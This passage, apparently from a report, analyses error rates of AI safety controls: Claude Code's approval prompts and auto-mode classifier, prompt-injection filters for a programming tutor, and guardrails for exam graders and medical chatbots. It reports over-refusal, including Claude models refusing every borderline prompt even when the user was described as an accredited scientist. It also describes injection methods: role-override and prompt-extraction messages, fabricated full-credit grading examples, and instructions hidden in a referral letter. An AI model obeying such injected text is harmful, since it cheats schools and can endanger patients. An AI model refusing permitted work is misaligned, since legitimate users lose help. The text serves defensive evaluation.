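Almost all refusals from Anthropic's models came with the same stated reason, a safety policy. Weidener and colleagues think this is consistent with a fixed filter, so the rates may reflect Anthropic's service more than over-refusal by the models. In a smaller test with 36 of the prompts, they tried several system prompts, including one that described the user as an accredited scientist doing approved work. The two Claude models in that test still refused every borderline and dual-use prompt.

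Ignoring a researcher's explanation of who they are is reasonable, since an attacker could write the same thing, but it means that an honest researcher can't remove the suspicion by explaining themselves. The operator would need to verify the researcher's identity outside the conversation and give verified users a different setting, which adds paperwork and reduces users' privacy.

Lipphardt et al. (2026) found that major providers moderated their web chat pages more strictly than their APIs. People who use the websites may therefore encounter more false alarms than developers who can write their own software to use the APIs.

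Evidence on language and dialect is more limited. Weidener and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, SORRY-Bench, as showing that dialect, phrasing and formatting can change refusal rates substantially, but that doesn't establish which speakers get more wrongful refusals. Kireyev analysed only English conversations, and Zheng and colleagues recruited only people in the US, so neither study can answer that question.

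### Approval prompts

An approval prompt is a permission check that leaves the decision to the user. It gives little protection once people stop reading it.

Anthropic's Claude Code lets a model write and run code on a developer's computer. By default, it used to ask for approval before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these prompts. That figure doesn't by itself prove carelessness, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%.

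An experiment gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. Anthropic then ran the same commands through the classifier in auto mode, which checks actions instead of asking the user about each one. The published counts give this table:

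| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89.0%. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone. The testers caught about 5% of the dangerous commands that the classifier missed.

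Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop would fit people paying less attention as prompts repeat, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous commands appeared. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

The setting was artificial in other ways. The testers weren't protecting their own files or employer, and may have assumed nothing in a test environment could do damage. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not for what, which could have made them more careful or more eager to finish. Real developers might do considerably better than 13.6%.

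Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells Claude Code and published the study to justify making auto mode the default. The comparison included only dangerous commands, so it measured two miss rates but no false positive rates.

### What the replacement gets wrong

The missing false positive rate has to come from an earlier test. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported both false positives and false negatives for the classifier. The classifier has a quick first stage and a slower second one, like the cascade that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5.

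| | False positive rate, 10,000 real actions | Miss rate, 52 real dangerous actions | Miss rate, 1,000 artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduced false positives by a factor of about 21, and Anthropic accepted the resulting rise in the miss rate on real cases, from 6.6% to 17%, in exchange for fewer interruptions.

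The 17% is imprecise because it rests on so few cases. Anthropic gives no count, but 9 out of 52 is 17.3%. The Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate the uncertainty in a proportion *p* measured on *n* cases, is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 9/52, *n* = 52 and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is about 9% to 30%, so the true miss rate on such cases could be half the reported rate or nearly twice it. For 0.4% of 10,000 actions, the interval is about 0.3% to 0.5%. Both calculations treat cases as independent. The 6.6% in the table doesn't match any whole number of cases out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.

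The samples have gaps that a confidence interval doesn't account for. All 10,000 actions came from Anthropic's own employees, whose work may differ from its customers'. Each of the 52 dangerous actions had been refused by an employee or flagged later, so the sample leaves out any that nobody noticed. An independent stress test on ambiguous tasks found much higher error rates.

Later tests of prompt injection provide limited evidence that auto mode helps, although their results were better. Trajectory Labs, working for Anthropic, made 720 attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Because the attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, the rule of three excludes a success rate above about 4% across scenarios, rather than the 0.4% that 720 independent attempts would support. The attackers had also prepared their text against an older model and couldn't adapt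 it to auto mode. Without auto mode, the newest Claude models had an average attack success rate of 0.09%, so there was almost no room to show an improvement.

### The price of a false alarm in auto mode

At a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 200 independent actions has a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block. The effect on the user depends on what happens after a block, so the false positive rate alone is not enough to judge it. If each block ended the session, it would be a serious nuisance. In auto mode, the model receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way, so a wrongful block typically adds one retry. The program goes back to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

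Anthropic found that business users who adopted auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests (sets of proposed code changes), but those teams may already have been more productive or have had more suitable work. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged for review, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and a language model graded the harm, so the difference can't be credited to auto mode alone.

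The results support reserving approval prompts for a few important decisions rather than abolishing them. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of requests to take a single action. Many of the plan rejections probably had nothing to do with security, but they show that people use judgement when a question seems worth answering. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

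### When users turn a control off

Burdensome controls can also increase the risk from attacks, because people work around them. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Some of these users may have wanted the program to work unattended, so the figures don't measure only fatigue from approval prompts.

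A control's effect depends on how often people leave it on. If a control stops 90% of attacks but annoys users so much that 30% of sessions run without it, it stops only 63% of attacks overall, assuming attacks are spread evenly across sessions. A control that stops 75% of attacks but stays on in 95% of sessions stops 71%. A test run with the controls switched on would rank the first higher, even though the second stops more attacks in use.

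For chatbots, the equivalent is switching to a model with weaker safeguards. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses votes between pairs of models to estimate how refusals affect market shares, but switching services takes more effort than voting.

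## Controls for tutors and grading systems in education

In a tutoring application, the attacker and the legitimate user are often the same person. A student might ask a programming tutor why a loop runs one time too many, and later that week, an hour before a deadline, tell it to ignore its instructions and write the whole program. If the attack succeeds, the student avoids the problem-solving that the school bought the tutor to support, but steals no data and learns nothing dangerous.

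Wrongful blocks can also do lasting harm. A beginner may not know how to reword a blocked question, as a professional programmer usually can, and may miss the lesson by not asking again. Many users are children, so developers have extra duties over what the application shows them and what data it keeps. In a grading system, the student is again the likely attacker. A successful attack raises a mark, and a false positive can lead to an accusation of cheating.

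### Rules on blocking and over-blocking

The UK Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025) is a set of product safety standards for England. In January 2026, the Department for Education revised them and added rules on how products affect learning. Products for learners should:

- "effectively and reliably" prevent users from generating or accessing harmful content, throughout a conversation and across languages, misspellings and abbreviations
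- offer robust protection against jailbreaking
- tell users when they have blocked harmful content and explain why, in language suited to the user's age
- start with hints or partial steps, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt by the learner
- track and report how often learners hand their thinking over to the system

The rule on full solutions is hard to apply for a filter that reads one message at a time. A student who writes "Show me the complete program" is trying to skip the work if they have written nothing, but is making a legitimate request if they have already made a genuine attempt. To distinguish the two cases, the application has to keep track of what the student has done.

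The standards set no maximum miss rate or false positive rate, so a school can't tell from them whether a filter that misses 5% of attacks is reliable enough. The department is working with University of Oxford researchers to show what the standards mean in practice, and the university asks for imagined scenarios and product concepts that do this in its *Call for Submissions*.

Schools also have their own duties under the Department for Education's *Keeping children safe in education* (2015), statutory safeguarding guidance that the department reissues every year. *Appropriate Filtering for Education settings* (2026), a guide for schools and filter suppliers, quotes a warning from an earlier edition of the safeguarding guidance that "over blocking" should not unreasonably restrict what children can be taught. It also cites a 2010 finding by Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, that pupils in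 schools with "managed" internet systems knew more about staying safe than pupils in schools with "locked down" ones.

The online safety chapter of the Department for Education's *KCSIE 2026* (2026), in force since 1 September 2026, tells schools to block harmful content "without unreasonably impacting teaching and learning". Schools must also have their filtering reviewed at least once every academic year and keep a record of the checks. During that review, they could run ordinary lesson questions through the filter and count how many it blocks.

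In the US, two privacy laws affect how developers can run and measure controls:

- The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) limits what federally funded schools may disclose from students' education records. A school can share records with a contractor without parents' consent if the contractor does work that staff would otherwise do, uses the records under the school's direct control, and uses them for nothing else.
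- The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) covers commercial online services that are aimed at children under 13 or knowingly collect their data. Operators generally need a parent's verifiable consent before they collect a child's personal information, and they may keep it only as long as reasonably necessary.

Neither law limits how many legitimate questions a filter may block, but both can make false positives harder to count. An operator finds false positives by reading blocked messages, and limits repeated attacks by linking flags to an account. Both activities require data about identifiable children, as does sending each message to another company's guardrail. Similarly, the English standards require products to log prompts and responses, but suppliers need permission before they use pupils' work to improve products or train models. A supplier may therefore have the messages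 it needs to improve its filter but not be allowed to use them that way.

### A test of controls for a programming tutor

*Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (Maiorano, 2026) compares three controls for a programming tutor intended for Brazilian institutions. The assumed attacker is a student who wants a complete solution and can only type messages. The test had 480 queries, of which 369 were injections and 111 were benign. Some injections told the tutor to drop its rules or act as an unrestricted developer, while others asked for its hidden instructions or disguised the request in code. The benign queries asked for explanations, hints and help with debugging. All the queries were artificial, written with the help of a language model and reviewed by hand.

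Maiorano's own control is a pipeline with four layers:

1. Thirty text patterns look for suspicious phrases in English and Portuguese. One of them matches "give", "full" and "solution" in that order, so that "give me a hint" passes.
2. An output check rejects answers that don't fit a fixed data format or that contain certain kinds of web code.
3. A sandboxing step encloses the student's text in markers, strips out invisible characters and limits its length.
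4. A session monitor slows or pauses students who trigger several blocks in a row or send queries very quickly.

The session monitor blocked nothing because the test treated every query as a separate conversation. The output check may not have been tested fairly either. Maiorano connected a tutor model only for a later experiment, so the main test apparently produced no real answers to check.

The other two controls were Meta's small classifier Prompt Guard and Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails toolkit. In this test, NeMo used GPT-4.1 to judge each query.

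| Control | Miss rate | False positive rate | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns alone | 69.65% | 0% | 0.03 ms |
| Four-layer pipeline | 46.34% | 0% | 2.50 ms |
| Prompt Guard | 38.48% | 3.60% | 74 ms |
| NeMo Guardrails | 0% | 16.22% | 1,471 ms |

Maiorano argues that a tutor should prioritize legitimate questions and that NeMo, which blocked about one benign query in six, is unsuitable for interactive lessons. NeMo's delay also varied, with one query in 20 taking longer than 4.7 seconds.

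Attacks made up 77% of the queries, which Maiorano describes as a worst case. If attacks made up 5% of the queries in a real class, and both of NeMo's error rates stayed the same, about three in four of the queries it blocked would not be attacks.

### How certain the error rates are

The pipeline blocked none of the 111 benign queries, but by the rule of three, its actual false positive rate could be as high as 2.7%. Maiorano reports almost the same limit from an exact calculation. At a rate of 2.7%, a class of 30 students who each ask 20 questions a week would have about 16 questions wrongly blocked each week.

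The same caution applies to NeMo's miss rate, but the paper gives it a 95% interval of 0% to 0%. Maiorano calculated the interval by bootstrapping, which measures how much the rate varies across many random samples drawn from the test results. Those results contained no misses, so every sample had a miss rate of zero. The usual upper bound for no misses in 369 attacks is about 0.8%. The paper does set such a bound for false positives, giving every rate of zero an upper limit of 2.70%, or 3/111.

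The difference in false positives between the pipeline and Prompt Guard comes from only four queries. McNemar's test, which the paper uses to compare miss rates, counts only the cases where two controls disagree. If each control were equally likely to be the one that wrongly blocked a query, the same control would be wrong on all four with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%. The four queries are therefore too little evidence to show that Prompt Guard blocks more legitimate questions than the pipeline.

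These calculations also assume independent, realistic queries, but Maiorano produced the queries from a fixed bank of personas and scenarios. Maiorano adjusted the text patterns so that they wouldn't match common educational phrases, and the benign queries consist of such phrases. A class of real 14-year-olds will use wordings that are in neither the benign queries nor the phrases Maiorano adjusted the patterns for.

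### Settings that beat the pipeline

Prompt Guard gives each query a score, and NeMo has strict, balanced and permissive configurations. Maiorano tried 11 thresholds for the first and all three configurations of the second. Some of them did better than the settings in the main comparison:

| Control and setting | Miss rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Four-layer pipeline | 46.3% | 0% |
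| Prompt Guard, default threshold (0.031) | 38.5% | 3.60% |
| Prompt Guard, threshold 0.05 | 40.7% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard, threshold 0.10 | 48.0% | 0% |
| NeMo, strict or balanced | 0% | 16.22% |
| NeMo, permissive | 2.4% | 0% |

At a threshold of 0.05, Prompt Guard missed fewer attacks than the pipeline and blocked no benign queries. Permissive NeMo also blocked none, and it missed only 9 attacks, compared with the pipeline's 171. Yet Maiorano writes that even aggressive thresholding doesn't let Prompt Guard match the pipeline's error rates "while preserving low latency". That is true only if 74 milliseconds counts as a long delay, and a student would hardly notice it next to the seconds a language model takes to write an answer.

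The paper makes a stronger case against permissive NeMo. It takes about 1.7 seconds per query, and the standard configuration cost $12.50 per 1,000 queries. If the permissive configuration costs the same, a class that sends 600 queries a day would cost $7.50 daily. Some schools couldn't justify that for one class, let alone every class. Others might pay it for a control that missed 2% of attacks instead of 46%.

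All of these settings were compared on the same 480 queries that produced the main results, so the best setting's performance may be partly due to chance. Prompt Guard's advantage over the pipeline is 21 attacks out of 369, which chance could explain. NeMo's advantage of 162 attacks is much too large to be due to chance, but its false positive rate of zero has the same 2.7% upper limit as the pipeline's.

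A threshold chosen on a small sample can miss its target, as Prompt Guard's default threshold did. Maiorano set it on separate queries to allow at most 1% false positives, but it produced 3.60% in the main test. If the 480 queries in that test were the remaining 80% of the data, as the description suggests, the separate sample had only about 28 benign queries. The threshold could then meet the target only by blocking none of them, and that result rules out only false positive rates above about 10%.

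### Portuguese speakers and beginners

The pipeline missed 25.1% of English injections and 73.5% of Portuguese ones. It stopped every English message that tried to give the tutor a new role, but none of the Portuguese ones. Maiorano found that the pipeline had no text pattern for about a third of the Portuguese injections. Others got through because an accent changed the spelling of a word.

The overall miss rate of 46.34% depends on how many injections were in each language. The published rates imply that 207 of the 369 injections were in English and 162 in Portuguese. The tutor is meant for Brazilian institutions, where students write in Portuguese, so the Portuguese miss rate of 73.5% is the better estimate for its users. A similar product in England would have trouble meeting the standard on filtering across multiple languages.

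The false positives were also uneven. Maiorano labelled each query with one of five personas, and NeMo blocked these shares of their benign queries:

| Persona | Benign queries | Blocked by NeMo | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious beginner | 21 | 6 | 28.57% |
| Career switcher | 20 | 5 | 25.00% |
| Teaching assistant | 26 | 4 | 15.38% |
| Student near a deadline | 22 | 2 | 9.09% |
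| Security tester | 22 | 1 | 4.55% |

(The paper gives only the rates and the total number of queries per persona, from which the counts follow.)

NeMo blocked the beginners most often, and two of Prompt Guard's four false positives were also beginners' queries. That would be a serious fault in a tutor, since beginners need the most help. They may be blocked more often because they lack the vocabulary for a precise question and instead write "just tell me how to fix it", which resembles an attempt to get the answer. But six blocks out of 21 are compatible with a true rate from 14% to 50%, and the personas are labels on artificial text, so a developer should check the result with real students.

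### Whether the missed injections produced solutions

To see what the 171 missed injections achieved, Maiorano sent them to GPT-4.1 with a system prompt telling it to act as a tutor. The model provider's content filter rejected 71 of them. The other 100 reached the tutor, which refused or redirected every one without producing any code. The whole system therefore had an attack success rate of zero in this test, even with a 46% miss rate at the input.

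The result depends on the layers behind the pipeline, so a school that used another model, a weaker system prompt or a provider without such a filter could get a different result. Maiorano notes this and adds that the software that checked the tutor's replies for leaked solutions relied on text patterns and could have missed subtle help. No successes among 171 injections still leaves an upper bound of about 1.7% on the success rate, and each injection was a single message, whereas a student can keep rewording a request.

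The study doesn't show whether the pipeline helps at all, because Maiorano didn't send the tutor the 198 injections that the pipeline had blocked. If the provider's filter and the tutor would have stopped those too, the pipeline did nothing extra to protect solutions in this test. The paper's 100% attack success rate for a system with no defence only means that no attacks are filtered out. A fair baseline would be the share of all 369 injections that succeed against the tutor without the pipeline.

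The study also did not measure how much the later layers hindered legitimate students. It does not report how many of the 111 benign queries the provider's filter would have rejected, or how many the tutor would have answered usefully. Maiorano ran no study with students or teachers, so there is no evidence yet on whether blocking these requests improves learning.

### Prompt injection in automatic grading

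Students usually submit an answer to an automatic grader once, get back only a mark, and can't discuss it with the model, so it is harder to learn from failed attempts than with a tutor. Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, tested whether students could still raise their marks under these conditions. They used five language models as graders and 30 questions in artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science, with 100 real student answers to each question.

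The attacker in the study doesn't know the question, the marking rubric or the model, and has to use the same text for every answer. The researchers tried three kinds of text:

- Hand-written instructions, such as one telling the grader to award full credit to the answer above.
- Instructions that a second language model wrote and revised, using only the marks from practice questions as feedback.
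- A set of 32 fabricated grading examples, in which poor or even blank answers received full marks with a detailed justification.

An attack counted as successful if the mark went up. On average, 56.9% of attacks succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant model. Both kinds of instruction succeeded against it less than 10% of the time, but the fabricated examples often succeeded. The hand-written instructions worked every time against Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model.

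However, a success can be a very small gain, and some successes may be due to chance. Models don't always give the same answer the same mark, so some marks would rise on a second grading without any attack. On the questions about artificial intelligence, the automatically written instructions succeeded against GPT-5 mini 28.8% of the time, but the average gain was only 3% of the scale and wasn't statistically significant. Grading the original answers twice would have shown how much of the success rate was noise, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

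Li and colleagues then tested two defences. One was a preventive instruction in the grader's prompt, which told it to distrust anything in the student's answer that looked like a command. The other was a separate guardrail that screened answers before grading. The best guardrail was PIGuard, an open detector of prompt injection. The attack success rates that remained were:

| Grader | Hand-written, with instruction | Hand-written, with PIGuard | Fabricated examples, with instruction | Fabricated examples, with PIGuard |
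|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 54.0% | 6.3% | 72.8% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.3% | 22.2% | 56.3% | 23.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.3% | 0.8% | 40.1% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.2% | 4.1% | 84.4% | 16.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.9% | 7.0% | 72.7% | 18.2% |

PIGuard did better than the instruction in every case. The 22.2% figure for Gemini is doubtful, because PIGuard missed only about 6% of the hand-written attacks in that part of the test. The researchers gave each flagged answer its original mark, so only missed attacks should have been able to succeed.

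A second specialized guardrail, OSS-Guard, caught 95.8% of the hand-written attacks but only 6.5% of the automatically written ones and 3.3% of the fabricated examples. A developer who tested it only on the hand-written attacks would have thought it was as good as PIGuard.

The fabricated examples may be easier to stop than the table suggests. An answer with 32 extra questions, answers and justifications is many times longer than any honest reply to a short question. A length limit in ordinary code should reject it with little effect on anyone else, though the researchers didn't test one. An attacker could use fewer examples, but the method relies on having many of them.

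### Honest answers that a grader's guardrail flags

Li and colleagues report the guardrails' precision and recall (the share of attacks caught) instead of their false positive rates. The missing rate follows from the published figures. With *P* for precision, *R* for recall and *k* for the number of attacks per honest answer in the test,

false positive rate = *kR*(1 − *P*) / *P*

The test with hand-written attacks and GPT-5 mini as grader had one attack for each honest answer. The formula gives PIGuard a false positive rate of about 1.4% on the questions about artificial intelligence, 0.6% on essays, 0.1% on earth science and zero on chemistry. The rate may be highest on artificial intelligence because students who write about language models use some of the same words as attackers.

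A false-positive rate of 1.4% per answer adds up over an exam. If errors were independent, an honest student who answered 20 such questions would have a 25% chance that PIGuard flags at least one. Most flags could also be wrong. PIGuard caught 92% of the fabricated examples on these questions. If one answer in 100 contained such an attack, about three in five flagged answers would come from honest students.

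OSS-20B-Instruct, a general-purpose model prompted to act as a guardrail, had more false positives. The paper describes its detection as strong, but under one of its two policies it flagged about 22% of the honest answers to the same questions on artificial intelligence.

The harm from a false positive depends on what the school does with a flagged answer. The researchers assumed the best case, in which the original mark is restored and a false positive does the student no harm. They acknowledge that restoring it would take extra work in practice. A school can get close to the best case by sending flagged answers to a teacher for marking. If it gives them zero or reports the student, even an error rate that looks negligible will lead to a series of false accusations.

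The preventive instruction can change the marks of honest students, although it flags nobody. Li and colleagues found an average change of less than 1% of the scale, which they call negligible. But a small average can include a few large changes. On a question marked from 0 to 3, an average change of 1% could mean that three answers in 100 moved by a whole mark. Some of that change would probably have happened on a second grading even without the instruction.

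### Alerts about students

The English standards also require products to alert school staff when a student seeks harmful content or shows signs of distress. The listed signs include mentions of suicide, references to conditions such as depression, and sudden increases in use at night. These alerts create another kind of false positive, because signs that could indicate a child in danger could also come from a student working late on a psychology essay.

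School monitoring software gives some idea of how such alerts work in practice, although it scans students' documents and messages for signs of violence or self-harm rather than protecting a language model. In 2025, the Associated Press analysed records from the school district of Lawrence, Kansas, which used monitoring software called Gaggle. Over ten months, Gaggle reported more than 1,200 incidents, and school officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues. More than 200 of those false alarms came from homework.

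The precision of the alerts was therefore a little over one third. The false positive rate is unknown, but if the software scanned a million harmless items, 800 false alarms would be a rate of 0.08%. It may be reasonable for a school to accept such a rate to find a few children at risk, if a person reviews each alert before anything happens to the student. In one photography class in Lawrence, the software wrongly detected nudity and removed the pictures from students' accounts, and the students had to use their own backup copies to show the mistake.

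## Controls for health questions and clinical assistants

When an application answers health questions, a missed attack and a wrongly blocked request can both injure someone. An attacker who hides text in a referral letter might get a clinical assistant to recommend a drug that the patient must not take, or to send the patient's records to a stranger. A guardrail might mistake a parent's question about swallowed tablets for a request for poisoning advice, and so delay the child's treatment. The parent may have only an hour or two to get help, whereas a student whom a tutoring application wrongly blocks can usually ask a teacher the next day.

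Both errors are also hard to avoid, because legitimate medical questions resemble harmful ones. A nurse needs to know what dose of a sedative stops a patient's breathing in order to stay well below it, and a poisoner wants the same number. The wording of the question often doesn't show which of them is asking.

### Patients and clinicians as users

A patient may be frightened, may not know the medical terms, and usually can't tell whether an answer is wrong or incomplete. But the same safe reply often works whether a patient's question is innocent or dangerous. Someone who asks how many painkillers are too many may have accidentally taken a double dose or be thinking of suicide. In either case, a good reply explains that an overdose can be serious before any symptoms appear and says how to get urgent help.

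That reply is nearly useless to clinicians, because they provide the urgent help it recommends. An emergency doctor needs the toxic dose and the treatment, and can check both against other references. A developer could therefore use a strict setting for the public and a looser one for clinicians, if the application can tell them apart, for example by a hospital login.

A login doesn't protect a clinical assistant against prompt injection. An honest doctor may ask the assistant to read a letter that contains an attacker's instructions. Clinical assistants can often open records and draft prescriptions, so a successful attack can do more damage than one on a public chatbot.

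### How health rules treat remaining risk

Health regulators and standards bodies dealt with residual risk long before language models existed. Their rules require organizations to find the risks, reduce them and justify what remains, but set no maximum miss rate or false positive rate.

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, including software. It uses residual risk in the same sense as above, and requires the manufacturer to:

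1. Identify hazards, including those from foreseeable misuse.
2. Estimate each risk and compare it with criteria that the manufacturer set beforehand.
3. Reduce unacceptable risks, first through safer design, then through protective measures, and last through warnings and training.
4. Evaluate the residual risk. If it is still unacceptable and further reduction isn't practicable, the manufacturer can proceed only if evidence shows that the medical benefits outweigh it.
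5. Check whether the controls have introduced new hazards.
6. Evaluate the overall residual risk of the device.

Step 5 requires the manufacturer to assess false positives in the same way as missed attacks, because a guardrail can create its own hazard, for example by withholding overdose advice. Step 3 ranks removing a dangerous function above filtering its output, and filtering above a disclaimer.

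The EU Medical Device Regulation legally requires a similar process, and manufacturers commonly use ISO 14971 to comply. The Regulation requires them to reduce risks as far as possible, but defines this as reducing them as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. A manufacturer therefore can't defend an extremely strict guardrail just by pointing to its low miss rate.

Whether the Regulation covers a chatbot depends on what its manufacturer intends it for, as shown by its labelling, instructions and advertising. Software intended to diagnose or treat disease is a medical device. A general-purpose chatbot doesn't become one just because people ask it about their symptoms, but a company that builds a diagnostic app on the same model has to comply.

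The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, applies to health insurers, most healthcare providers, and contractors that handle patient information for them. These organizations must analyse the risks to electronic health information and reduce them to a "reasonable and appropriate" level, considering their size and capabilities, the cost of security measures, and how likely and serious each risk is. The rule would cover an assistant that reads a hospital's records, but generally not a consumer chatbot into which someone pastes their own test results.

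HIPAA's Security Rule mainly addresses leaks and tampering, not bad advice. It also protects availability, meaning authorized people can get the information when they need it. A control that locks a doctor out of a patient's record can therefore be a security failure as well as an inconvenience.

DCB0129 is a mandatory NHS standard for manufacturers of health IT systems used in publicly funded care in England. The manufacturer must appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer and keep a hazard log that records each hazard's causes, controls and residual risk. A companion standard, DCB0160, places similar duties on the organization that deploys the system. The standards would apply to an assistant that a hospital uses in patients' care, but not to a chatbot that a patient finds independently.

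A hazard log can list both errors side by side. Three invented entries might look like this:

| Hazard | Possible cause | Control | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant recommends a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy | Hidden instructions in a letter | Ordinary code checks every recommended drug against the patient's record | The record doesn't mention the pregnancy |
| The assistant withholds advice on an overdose | A guardrail treats the question as a request for self-harm advice | The block message says how to get urgent help | The user closes the app without reading it |
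| The assistant reveals another patient's record | A user's prompt or hidden instructions in a document | The assistant can open only the current patient's record | Someone else is using the clinician's account |

A manufacturer then needs error rates to estimate how likely each entry is, and benchmarks supply some of them.

### Guardrails on dangerous medical questions

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests models and guardrails on MedHarm, a set of 1,100 harmful medical queries. The set has 110 queries on each of ten subjects, including covert poisoning, deliberate overdose and harm to pregnant women. About 40% are written as if a professional, such as a toxicologist, were asking. Language models drafted the queries, and people with medical backgrounds discarded or rewrote them.

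For legitimate questions, the researchers used 1,000 items from MedQA, a collection of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The paper's main results and an appendix give different figures for the same guardrails:

| Guardrail | Harmful queries caught | Published count, out of 1,100 | Benign questions blocked | Same rate in the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-1B | 98.6% | 1,085 (98.6%) | 7.4% | 6.4% |
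| Granite-Guardian-3.2-3B | 97.5% | 1,063 (96.6%) | 3.8% | – |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 98.5% | 1,044 (94.9%) | 5.3% | 1.3% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 46.0% | 506 (46.0%) | 0.2% | 0.1% |

For Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma, the published percentages of harmful queries caught don't match the counts. ShieldGemma's miss rate is either 1.5% or 5.1%, and its false positive rate is either 5.3% or 1.3%. Depending on which figures are right, ShieldGemma is either much better than Llama Guard or about as good.

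The figures for Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation model are consistent enough to show that their operating points differ widely. Suppose a health service receives 100,000 questions, of which 100 are harmful. At the rates in the main results, Llama Guard would catch about 99 of the harmful questions and block about 7,400 legitimate ones. OpenAI's model would catch 46 and block about 200. Llama Guard would therefore stop 53 more harmful questions, but would wrongly block about 137 more legitimate ones for each. That might be worthwhile if each missed question led to a poisoning, but many of the answers would be available in a textbook or refused by the model anyway.

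The benign questions probably make the false positive rates lower than they would be in a hospital. An exam question typically describes a patient and asks for the diagnosis or the next step in treatment. It rarely asks what dose would kill someone. A guardrail could distinguish most of these questions from MedHarm's harmful queries by their subject, without judging the asker's purpose.

Li and colleagues give examples of harder questions that Llama Guard wrongly blocked. One is about relieving breathing distress in a dying patient, and another is about sedating intensive care patients without suppressing their breathing. Palliative and intensive care staff ask such questions as part of their work, so the false positive rate on their questions could be far above 7.4%. A hospital would have to test the guardrail on questions from those departments to measure the rate.

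The harmful queries may also be easier to recognize than other attacks. In Young's comparison of guardrails, the same versions of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma missed 42% and 55% of a broader set of attacks. Like results from other fixed test sets, the low miss rates on the harmful queries don't apply to persistent attackers.

### Whether a guardrail adds to the model's own refusals

MedHarm also includes the share of harmful queries that get an unsafe answer from the whole system, as judged by a language model. For four of the models, the shares were:

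| Model | No guardrail | With OpenAI omni-moderation | With Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20.7% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 38.9% | 22.9% | 0.1% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 61.8% | 34.0% | 0.1% |

OpenAI's moderation model blocked 46% of the harmful queries, but this made no measurable difference to the first model's unsafe answers and reduced Qwen's by only 11%. These two models would have handled most of the blocked queries safely anyway. OpenBioLLM handles few queries safely by itself, so its unsafe answers fell by 45%, almost the same as the share of queries blocked. A developer can't estimate what a guardrail adds without testing it with the model it will protect.

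Medical training can weaken a model's safeguards, so a hospital can't assume that a medical model such as OpenBioLLM is the safer choice. Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical, a medical version of the first model in the table, gave unsafe answers to 61.2% of the queries, compared with 1.6% for the original. Another medical model, Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B, was safer than its base model, giving unsafe answers to 23.9% of the queries compared with 59.7%. Its training data included examples of safe behaviour as well as medical knowledge, which Li and colleagues suggest explains the difference.

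### The fall in safe helpfulness

The researchers also scored each response for safe helpfulness, which required leaving out usable harmful details while still giving appropriate guidance, such as how to get help. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 96.2 out of 100 without a guardrail and 1.3 with Llama Guard in front of it.

The researchers scored safe helpfulness only on the harmful queries, so this fall shows the effect on people whose questions should not get a direct answer. It doesn't measure lost help for legitimate users. Without the guardrail, the model usually refused and gave some guidance. The guardrail stopped the question from reaching the model and gave the user a standard refusal, which scored zero.

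The score of 1.3 with Llama Guard follows almost entirely from its miss rate. Llama Guard let 1.4% of the queries through, and the model scored 96.2 by itself. Multiplying the two gives 1.3. The same calculation for OpenAI's moderation model, which let through 54%, gives 52, close to the measured 50.8. ShieldGemma's score was also 1.3, which fits its published catch rate of 98.5% much better than its published count.

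The poor score therefore results mostly from the block message, which a developer can rewrite. Adding an emergency number and a poison centre's contact details should raise safe helpfulness without changing either error rate. A suicidal person's question about a lethal dose is a harmful query under MedHarm's definition, and a bare refusal may leave that person without a source of help.

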